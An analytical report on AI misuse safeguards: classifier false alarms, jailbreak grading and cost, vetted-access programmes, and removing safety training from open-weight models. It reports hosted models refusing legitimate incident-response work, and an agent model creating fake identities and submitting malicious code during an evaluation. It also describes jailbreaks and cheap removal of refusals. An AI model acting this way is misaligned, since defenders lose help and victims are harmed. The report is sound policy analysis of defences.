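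The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets a user past the classifier but only into the margin, where the answers are unlikely to be dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak elicits one dangerous behaviour, while a universal jailbreak, the kind developers fear most, elicits a whole class of them.

Blocking suspicious requests also burdens legitimate users. When Anthropic retrained its cyber classifier in June to stop a technique that Amazon researchers had reported, the new version blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

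In biology the margin was at first so wide that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new version diverted about 85% fewer biology requests, and people could now ask Fable 5 about their symptoms or lab results. So by Anthropic's later judgement, the great majority of what the original filter caught had been fine to answer.

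The improvement is encouraging because it came from reading content more carefully, without new information about users. But it stopped where content alone could not show intent. Fable 5 still would not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design, which ruled out most professional biology. Legitimate and dangerous work can overlap in these fields. Researchers who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers know about this overlap and present dangerous work as ordinary research.

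### Grading jailbreaks

Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain, or how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different offensive tasks it works for;
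- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a provisional level. Assessors may raise this level, for example if the developer has no quick fix, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the level is 0, however broad or well known the jailbreak is.

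Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. Jailbreaking a model into finding Log4Shell at that time, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

Grading a jailbreak by what attackers gain from it makes sense. It also suits Anthropic, which maintains that weaker models could find the same flaws Fable 5 did in the Amazon report that led to the US export order in June. A jailbreak like that would rate very low on Anthropic's scale.

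### Why most alarms are false

Because malicious requests are rare, even an excellent classifier can flag far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and that its classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

Malicious requests flagged: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

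Legitimate requests flagged: 99,999,000 × 0.01 = 999,990

Share of flags that are right: 990 ÷ 1,000,980 ≈ 0.1%

Only about one flag in a thousand is right. For half the flags to be right, the classifier would have to flag no more than about one legitimate request in 100,000.

How much this matters depends on what the provider does with a flag. If it only withholds the answer, the filter performs very well, stopping 99% of malicious requests but only 1% of legitimate ones, a Targetedness Ratio of 99 in Anderljung and Hazell's terms. But if the provider treated each flag as proof of guilt and banned the user, it would ban about a thousand innocent people for every guilty one, assuming each request came from a different person.

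Further evidence can greatly raise the odds that a flagged request is malicious. Before the classifier runs, the odds that a request is malicious are 1 to 99,999. A flag is 99 times as likely for a malicious request as for a legitimate one, so it multiplies the odds by 99, to about 1 to 1,010. Each further piece of evidence multiplies them again. The figures in the last two rows of this table are also invented.

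| Evidence, added in turn | How many times likelier if the request is malicious | Odds of malice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 99,999 | 0.001% |
| The classifier flags the request | 99 | 1 to 1,010 | 0.1% |
| The account has repeatedly tried to get round the safeguards | 100 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| The owner of the target network reports a break-in | 100 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Evidence can also lower the odds that a request is malicious. If the provider learns after the flag that the account belongs to a security firm, and this is 50 times as likely for a legitimate request as for a malicious one, those odds fall from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 50,000. To get such evidence, the provider has to check who the user is, which no filter can do from the request alone.

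The multiplication works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If a user rephrases a harmless question and triggers the same classifier again, the provider learns almost nothing new, because the classifier is probably making the same mistake twice.

Developers try to get a more independent second opinion by checking conversations in stages. OpenAI runs a fast classifier that picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which compares the answer with a list of threats. On a deliberately difficult test set for GPT-5.6, the whole system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cyber cases. OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate alongside these figures, so readers can't work out from them what share of the system's flags are correct.

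OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an outside test by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of benign ones. The figures for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, were 66.2% and 99%. Astra therefore stops more of the dangerous requests, but a refusal from it is weaker evidence that the request was dangerous, because it also refused nearly one in twenty benign requests, compared with about one in a hundred for Sol. Sol was about 66 times as likely to refuse a dangerous request as a benign one, whereas Astra was only about 18 times as likely.

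### Harm made of harmless parts

A harmful project may consist of requests that are each unobjectionable. A fraudster could ask for a polite email on Monday, a web page with a login form on Tuesday and a summary of a company's staff directory on Wednesday. The provider's classifier would be right to pass all three, so making it better at judging single requests wouldn't help. OpenAI includes this in its threat model for Astra, noting that users can combine permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools".

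Looking at whole accounts helps somewhat. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is much easier to identify malicious users afterwards than to judge requests one at a time. An investigator has time to think, may have hundreds of requests from the same account to compare, and can sometimes match them to an attack that has already happened. But by then the user already has the answers. Reviewing accounts also fails if the user spreads the work over several providers, as the dating-app studio that Anthropic caught had done for its own reasons.

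Long projects are harder for attackers when the individual steps look harmful, because a filter can block any of them. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks with its models take dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so an attack that needed a new jailbreak for each would soon become impractical. Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful steps and an attack has five. If the filter's mistakes are independent, all five steps get through about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0003). Testers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because the trick that gets the first step through also gets the others through, so the mistakes are no longer independent.

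### How hard the filters are to fool

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has repeatedly found such jailbreaks. In April 2026 it found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). According to Anthropic's model card for Fable 5, cited by CNAS, AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. But Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it presumably did not count this one as universal.

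GPT-5.6 held up no better than its predecessor when AISI tested it. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and that they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. Unlike a real attacker, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and they learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An equally skilled outsider would therefore probably need longer.

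*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, estimates the cost for attackers with less skill. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic components, used software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemistry or cybersecurity. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000.

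The two sets of results are compatible, because GPT-5.6 resisted an automated system that recombines known tricks but not experts with inside information. FAR.AI says that its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. Even a cost of $14,000 would deter only a casual attacker, not an intelligence service or a successful ransomware gang.

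Defences against jailbreaks have improved, though. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, the later one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, although they had more access than ordinary users. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and the company then took steps to block them.

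OpenAI also tested Astra with its external filters switched off, using a fixed set of attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber attacks, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most severe biology category, it refused 98.2%, compared with 10.3% for Sol. These comparisons favour Astra because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacking program whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise those attacks.

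This suggests that filters can make an attacker's work slow and expensive, and that the best-defended models are now much harder to fool than the worst. A determined expert may still succeed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say that some jailbreaks will probably always exist.

### A defender locked out

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing open-weight models, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems through a malicious dataset. The agent had taken passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face turned first to leading hosted models to reconstruct what had happened.

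According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had to submit large quantities of real attack commands and exploit code to analyse the log, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's premises.

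The original post did not name the hosted models, but Fortune (2026), citing a later Hugging Face account, reported that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". Anthropic classifies log analysis and incident response as benign, so its safeguards were blocking work that it wanted to allow. A classifier that looks for exploit code will also find it in the logs of an attack.

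Hugging Face didn't yet know which model had attacked it. OpenAI later said that a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had driven the incident, so this was apparently not a case of misuse. The defenders would have had the same trouble with a human intruder. They had to work quickly, and the safeguards delayed them without slowing the attacker.

Hugging Face says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack. That is good advice for anyone with the hardware, though Hugging Face's business benefits when people use open-weight models. We can't tell from this case how often defenders run into this problem, but OpenAI's tests of defensive work suggest that it isn't unusual. Outside its programme for vetted users,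 Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks in which a defender needed a sample exploit to check whether a flaw was real.

### Between refusal and full help

A provider that is unsure about a request can answer part of it instead of refusing. OpenAI trains its models to give what it calls safe completions, and measures whether the answer contains anything its policies disallow instead of whether the model refused. Someone who asks how a toxin works might get an explanation of its effects on the body but no help with producing it. The provider then has less need to judge intent, because the answer is acceptable whoever receives it. But the answer is little use to a toxicologist who needs the omitted information.

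Anthropic sends blocked requests to a weaker model. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests to Fable 5 that a cyber classifier had blocked. From August, blocked biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. A user whose harmless request is blocked by mistake therefore gets a somewhat worse answer, while a malicious user gets only the help that Anthropic already offers to everyone. The arrangement is only as safe as the weaker model, and the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's September cases used only weaker models. The weaker model may also refuse the request, as Hugging Face discovered.

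OpenAI also varies the boundary by account. It trained Astra with a second, stricter set of limits that rules out most dual-use cyber requests, and it can switch these limits on for users whose earlier behaviour looks risky. Depending on what its monitors find, it may watch an account more closely, apply the stricter limits, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend them. A provider can justify milder measures with weaker evidence. If only one flag in a thousand is right, it can still justify giving slightly worse answers to everyone it flags, but it needs much more than a flag to ban anyone.

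### Holding the model back

All these methods require a filter good enough for the model behind it, and the standard rises as models improve. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether anyone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. Amodei also announced in the essay, published on 30 November, that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The company had judged them too weak for more capable models, according to the passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause delayed some launches.

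Anthropic benefits from a reputation for caution, but it loses sales when it delays a launch, so its low opinion of its own classifiers deserves some weight. It faced a similar choice in June, when it released Fable 5 with a filter so broad that it blocked almost every question about biology. This time it decided to delay public release until the filter was ready.

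## Judging the user instead of the request

If a provider's filter can't distinguish a hired security tester from an intruder, the provider can try to find out who is asking. It checks some users in advance, gives those it approves a model that refuses less, and keeps the ordinary filter for everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both built programmes like this in 2026, mainly for cybersecurity.

### Four facts a check can establish

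Vetting can mean checking a user's identity, affiliation, authority or present purpose. Authority is whether they have permission to attack a particular system or work with a particular material. Present purpose is what they intend to do with the answer now.

| Fact | Evidence for it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Government photo ID, a live selfie | Whether the person is honest |
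| Affiliation | A company email address, a business registration, an entry in a professional registry | Whether the employer knows about the work |
| Authority | A contract, the system owner's permission, an institution's approval of a research project | Whether this request stays within the permission |
| Present purpose | A description of the work, earlier test reports, recent activity on the account | Whether the description is true |

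Identity is the easiest of these to check, although in June 2026 Anthropic could not even verify its customers' nationality. It is also the least informative, since an intruder can hold a valid passport. Checking identity is useful mainly because it lets a provider report a named person to the police. That risk deters people with careers to lose, but not a hacker who works for a hostile government.

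For hacking, the user's authorisation matters most, but it covers only particular systems for a limited time. A firm that tested a bank's network in March may have no right to test it in June, so a provider that wanted to verify authorisation would have to do so for every job.

In practice both companies largely take the user's word that a test is authorised, and an intruder would give that word as an honest tester would. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires a company's own testing team to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. OpenAI tells its users to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

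Some of the other evidence has the same weakness. Anthropic accepts professional certificates in offensive security, which show that applicants have the skills they claim. But a dishonest applicant with those skills is more dangerous than one without them.

No document can establish what someone will do later. A person may pass every check honestly and then lose their job, run into debt or change their mind. A provider that relies on vetting therefore also needs to limit what approved users can do, monitor them, and be able to revoke their access.

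### OpenAI's programme, from pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI started the pilot because, it said, restrictions on ambiguous requests had obstructed honest work. Users could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and research teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only scheme. Willison's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) reports that users verified their identity with a photo of a government ID, and that Persona, an outside company, processed it.

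On 14 April OpenAI added further tiers to its trusted access programme. Users in the highest tier could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. It could also analyse compiled software without the source code, which helps when studying malware. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the programme, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), but it first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

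OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how much the user's status changes the answer. In its demonstration, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in widely used web software. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. If the user has trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on. It still declines to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber complies.

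The approved user has supplied context that the wording of the request lacked. But the last step depends on whether the user has permission to attack that website, which the published exchange doesn't establish. The exchange shows only that the model relies on the user's access tier. OpenAI says it pairs the permissive model with stronger verification, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse, so it may check for permission elsewhere.

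OpenAI gave its current programme, Daybreak, two tiers on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that this came days after OpenAI delayed its Astra model, which had shown critical hacking abilities in testing. Many defenders had also faced high refusal rates from several developers' models. By late 2026 the tiers worked as follows.

| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
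|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | | Individuals and organisations | Organisations |
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching code | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking patches | Penetration testing, developing exploits |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| Specialised cyber models | None | None | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

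An individual who wants Blue access must be an adult with a paid plan. They first secure their account with at least two sign-in methods, one of which must be a physical security key, a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy off it. OpenAI then disables sign-in by password or text message. Next, the applicant verifies their identity and registers the key for Daybreak, and OpenAI decides whether to approve them. After approval, the reduced refusals stay off until somebody turns them on.

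### Anthropic's programme, from Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic began with a list of organisations it had chosen. On 7 April it launched Project Glasswing, which let them use Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations. Anthropic had no plans to release the model generally. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

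In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original group, which it now put at roughly 50. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the new organisations came from more than 15 countries and had to meet security requirements before using the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. It was choosing organisations by how much damage a flaw in their software could do, whereas OpenAI was admitting people who could show that they were defenders.

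Anthropic's method uses the model where repairs matter most, and about 200 organisations are easier to supervise than thousands of individuals. But it leaves out most defenders. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It also said that it didn't have safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either.

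On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single list with three tiers, all of which include recent Mythos models.

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. It is open to individuals, who must show a photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
- Red Team Access covers penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 people in an organisation. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for a year, employ two certified testers, and supply a recent contract, test report or client reference.
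- Specialized Access covers attacks on the most critical systems, such as power grids and flight software, for up to 25 people. Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. The Glasswing members moved into this tier.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let individuals apply only for the defensive tier and reserve help with attacks for organisations. For approved individuals, Anthropic reduces the cyber safeguards on its strongest models, while OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on Astra.

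### Biology

OpenAI has a similar programme for biologists. According to *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation must have a verifiable identity, and the applicant must be able to show that they belong to it and may apply on its behalf. The research purpose must also fit the organisation's mission, so a vaccine laboratory would have an easier case to make than a marketing company.

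OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life sciences, as a research preview in April. It has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a related scheme for vetted developers and government partners who work on biological threats. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards on for everyone in its three cyber tiers.

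Affiliation matters more in biology than in hacking. Nobody can authorise the use of a virus the way a bank can authorise an attack on its own network, so authority comes mainly from the institution that approves the research. The dangerous steps also happen in a laboratory, where colleagues may notice them and OpenAI can't. OpenAI's terms reflect this by referring to whistleblowing channels, controls against insiders and a named person who oversees access, and by requiring institutions to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

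### Hard cases

An independent researcher can prove their identity but has no affiliation to show. Both companies now admit such people to their defensive tiers, which is an improvement on admitting only a list of large companies. But someone who finds flaws for a living often needs to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and that work is mostly restricted to tiers that admit only organisations. In biology, a lone researcher can't apply to OpenAI's programme at all. These rules make sense if employers provide supervision, but they exclude honest amateurs as well as dangerous ones.

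A vetted employee who turns against their employer is harder to deal with, because every check was correct when the provider made it. Anthropic's limits on user numbers and its requirement for background checks reduce the risk. But a penetration tester who decides to rob a former client will ask for the same kind of exploit as before, against a different target. The provider could notice this if it had a list of the systems each user may attack, but neither company's published requirements include one. Security firms might object to providing such a list because it would reveal their clients.

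When an account is stolen, the provider serves someone other than the person it vetted. This has already happened with ordinary accounts, as with the activist who ran a whole campaign on other customers' access keys. Physical security keys help a great deal, because a thief can't sign in with a password alone. Anthropic also makes organisations in its defensive tier replace their software access keys every seven days, and will stop allowing long-lived keys there on 15 December. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests from software only if they come from internet addresses the customer registered. None of these measures stops a thief who controls an approved user's computer while that user is signed in.

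A provider may not be able to see customers who come through a reseller. OpenAI forbids Daybreak users to resell or share their access. Anthropic allows some indirect use, reasoning that a person who receives only a finished product can't steer the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security tools that run Mythos in the background and return, for example, a list of patches, without letting the customer ask the model for an exploit.

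This is much safer than giving the customer the model, but the output can still be dangerous, because a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends its scanning product for code the customer owns, but ownership is hard to establish for open-source software, which anyone can copy.

AI agents raise a further problem because they use their owners' permissions but may not do what their owners want. Someone could hide instructions in a file that a security firm's agent reads, and if the agent followed them, an outsider would be using the firm's approved access. An agent may also misbehave without outside interference. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that during a UK AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anthropic called the behaviour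 severe.

AISI is about as trustworthy a user as a provider could find, but Anthropic learned nothing from vetting AISI about what the agent would do. The agent's behaviour was not strictly misuse, but that distinction doesn't matter to the victim of an attack. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI has responded to the general problem by urging Daybreak users to run its programming agent, Codex, in a mode that reviews actions.

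### The Mythos leak

At least one group has used a restricted model without permission. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes a small group on a private Discord channel who reached Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they used this person's access and guessed where Anthropic had put the model. They based the guess on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

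According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence, and its members said they were only exploring. They reportedly carried out no cyberattacks, but they had used the model continuously since its launch and still had access two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

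The weak point was a contractor's environment, where someone with legitimate access to one thing could find another. Putting the model at an unannounced address gave little protection once somebody knew how Anthropic chose its addresses. Anthropic's choice of partners does not seem to have been the problem, since nobody has suggested that Apple or JPMorganChase let the group in. Even when the list of approved customers is short, every supplier with access to the provider's systems adds another way in.

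The length of the intrusion is also worrying. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the group from outside rather than from its own monitoring. This isn't surprising, because curious people asking harmless questions from inside an approved environment would look much like approved users, but it means other leaks could have gone unnoticed.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper that Google supported, lists seven security risks of letting outsiders test a model, including credential compromise and access persistence. The principles behind its remedies include giving each person only the access they need and making that access expire. Expiry might have ended the Discord group's access sooner, though it wouldn't have kept them out on the first day.

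### Watching the account over time

After approving a user, a provider can watch for suspicious behaviour. Some patterns are suspicious in anyone, such as rewording a blocked request twenty times. Others are suspicious only because they don't fit what the user said when applying. A hospital's security team has good reason to analyse malware found on the hospital's computers, but no obvious reason to write an exploit for a bank's payment system. A sudden change in working hours, location or volume of use may mean that somebody has stolen the account.

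Vetting therefore helps monitoring by giving the provider something to compare the user's behaviour with. Monitoring helps with a vetted employee who later decides to misuse the model, which no initial check can do. But monitoring works best against people who act out of character. Someone who planned the misuse from the start can describe their work in broad terms and build up months of ordinary use first.

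There is little public evidence of how well this works for vetted users. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts covers malicious cyber activity across its services, not just among vetted users. Neither company's programme rules give the number of approved users it has removed, or how many of them later proved innocent. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether vetted users rarely misuse their access or are rarely caught doing so.

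The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI removed an undisclosed number of individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical error in its verification process, and asked them to reapply. It did not say whether the error had let in anyone who should have been refused.

Monitoring reduces users' privacy, because a provider has to keep records to look for patterns in them. Anthropic normally requires members of its cyber programme to let it retain their data and, by default, to let people review what its automated systems flag. A security firm's data may include a client's passwords and details of unrepaired flaws. A provider that stores such data for many firms becomes an attractive target for attackers. Individuals also have to hand over a passport or driving licence, sometimes to an outside company.

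Anthropic does not retain the requests and answers of some exempt organisations, and they can use the cyber programme on the same terms. This protects confidential work but leaves Anthropic with less evidence if something goes wrong. Anthropic is also preparing a system that will let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit permissive models where it couldn't see how people used them, particularly on other companies' platforms. For GPT-6 Cyber, it now requires customers whose data it doesn't retain to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing.

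### Who gets approved, and who can object

When access is valuable, deciding who gets it is a form of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with the model can find flaws that its competitors miss, so a firm that is refused access may lose customers.

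OpenAI has presented its programme as the fairer one. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, said nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI promised to use "clear, objective criteria" such as identity verification, and to automate the decisions over time so they would not be arbitrary.

OpenAI's practice falls short of this. One factor in its decisions is an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is hardly an objective test. If verification fails, OpenAI's support staff can't overturn the result or give details of the checks behind it. Some applicants may be able to try again, but an honest person who doesn't know what went wrong will struggle to correct it. The biology programme's terms let OpenAI suspend access at its sole discretion.

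Anthropic now publishes more detail. It lists the documents each kind of applicant needs for Red Team Access, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough. The general reasons it gives for refusing an organisation include work outside defence, doubts about who the organisation is, and customers who are mainly military, intelligence or police. A refused applicant can apply again after seven days with better evidence, but Anthropic judges the second application too. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its own discretion.

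A full account of the checks would help impostors pass them, so there is a case for keeping the fraud tests private. But that is no reason for the company that sells the model to be the only judge of complaints, since an independent reviewer could see the evidence in confidence. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but it didn't propose letting that body hear appeals.

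In the meantime, a defender who expects to need help in an emergency should apply in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand was making Red Team decisions take longer in the autumn. Even two days would have been a long wait for Hugging Face after its break-in. Its staff instead used an open-weight model, which required no application.

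## Why published weights escape restrictions

Like Hugging Face, an attacker can use an open-weight model without applying for access. If the model is good enough for the job, people whom a gatekeeper refuses can use it instead, so the third premise of the argument for control fails. For the most part, nobody can restrict how they use it, although the largest models are still expensive to run.

### Why a release cannot be undone

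In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. OpenAI published it in August 2025, and people were downloading it more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could have offered a correction but could not have replaced the copies people had already downloaded.

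Most software users install updates because they want the fixes, but when an update makes a model refuse more requests, the people it is meant to stop have a strong reason to keep the old copy.

Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains that evidence of misuse is mostly anecdotal because no provider sees what people ask a model on their own computers. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get round a model's safeguards, and another recommended a tool for removing them. The evidence is stronger for images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

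Even tracking open-weight models is difficult, because people in many countries modify, merge and republish them. With current methods, working out which models on Hugging Face descend from which would take millions of pairwise comparisons.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones. Those flaws are harder to find through a hosted service, where the provider can monitor the attempts.

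### Why a model's own refusals don't bind its holder

Some safeguards, such as safety classifiers, are separate programs. A developer can publish a classifier along with its model's weights, and a careful company may want to use it, but anyone who runs the model can leave it out. Trained refusals are harder to remove because they are part of the weights, but further training can remove them.

The extra training takes little computing power because the model already knows the relevant biology or programming. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it processes trillions of words. The developer then teaches it when to decline requests in a much shorter stage, which leaves most of that knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper"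 over a model's abilities, so a little more training can revive an ability that seemed lost.

Closed models have the same weakness, but outsiders normally can't modify the weights to exploit it unless the provider sells fine-tuning on its own servers. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a few dollars' worth of this service was once enough to remove a commercial model's safety behaviour. That provider could inspect the training data or stop selling the service, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can do neither.

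### What removal costs

Removing a model's safeguards used to require an expert. Michigan Public reported that by May 2026, free software could do it in as little as a few minutes, and a laptop costing about $400 was enough for a small model. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

Removing the safeguards from larger models takes more work, but not much money. The Combating Terrorism Center cites a case in which less than $200 of computing reduced the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to roughly 1%. People have stripped the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and researchers have shown that it can be done to Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights. Nobody has publicly established whether the same methods work on the newest and largest models.

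The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. But one skilled person can remove them and publish the result for everyone else.

In a pilot study published by the Combating Terrorism Center, Tech Against Terrorism put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and got full refusals in 57% of cases. The models that were best at refusing included Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. But two of the 27 had had their safety training deliberately removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. A good refusal score for an open-weight model is therefore reassuring about ordinary users, but it is little evidence of what the model would do for someone willing to alter it.

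Removing safeguards can also make a model perform measurably worse, according to the Combating Terrorism Center article, though the effect on the largest models is uncertain. But when OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse almost no unsafe requests, the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A skilled team can therefore avoid the damage, but amateurs may not, because OpenAI had better training tools than most attackers.

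The same article responds to sceptics who say that terrorists prefer cheap and simple technology. It argues that a model stripped of its safeguards and run on a private computer is cheap and simple, and that no company can watch it or cut off access. This is a fair reply for small models but a much weaker one for frontier-scale models, which are neither cheap nor simple to run.

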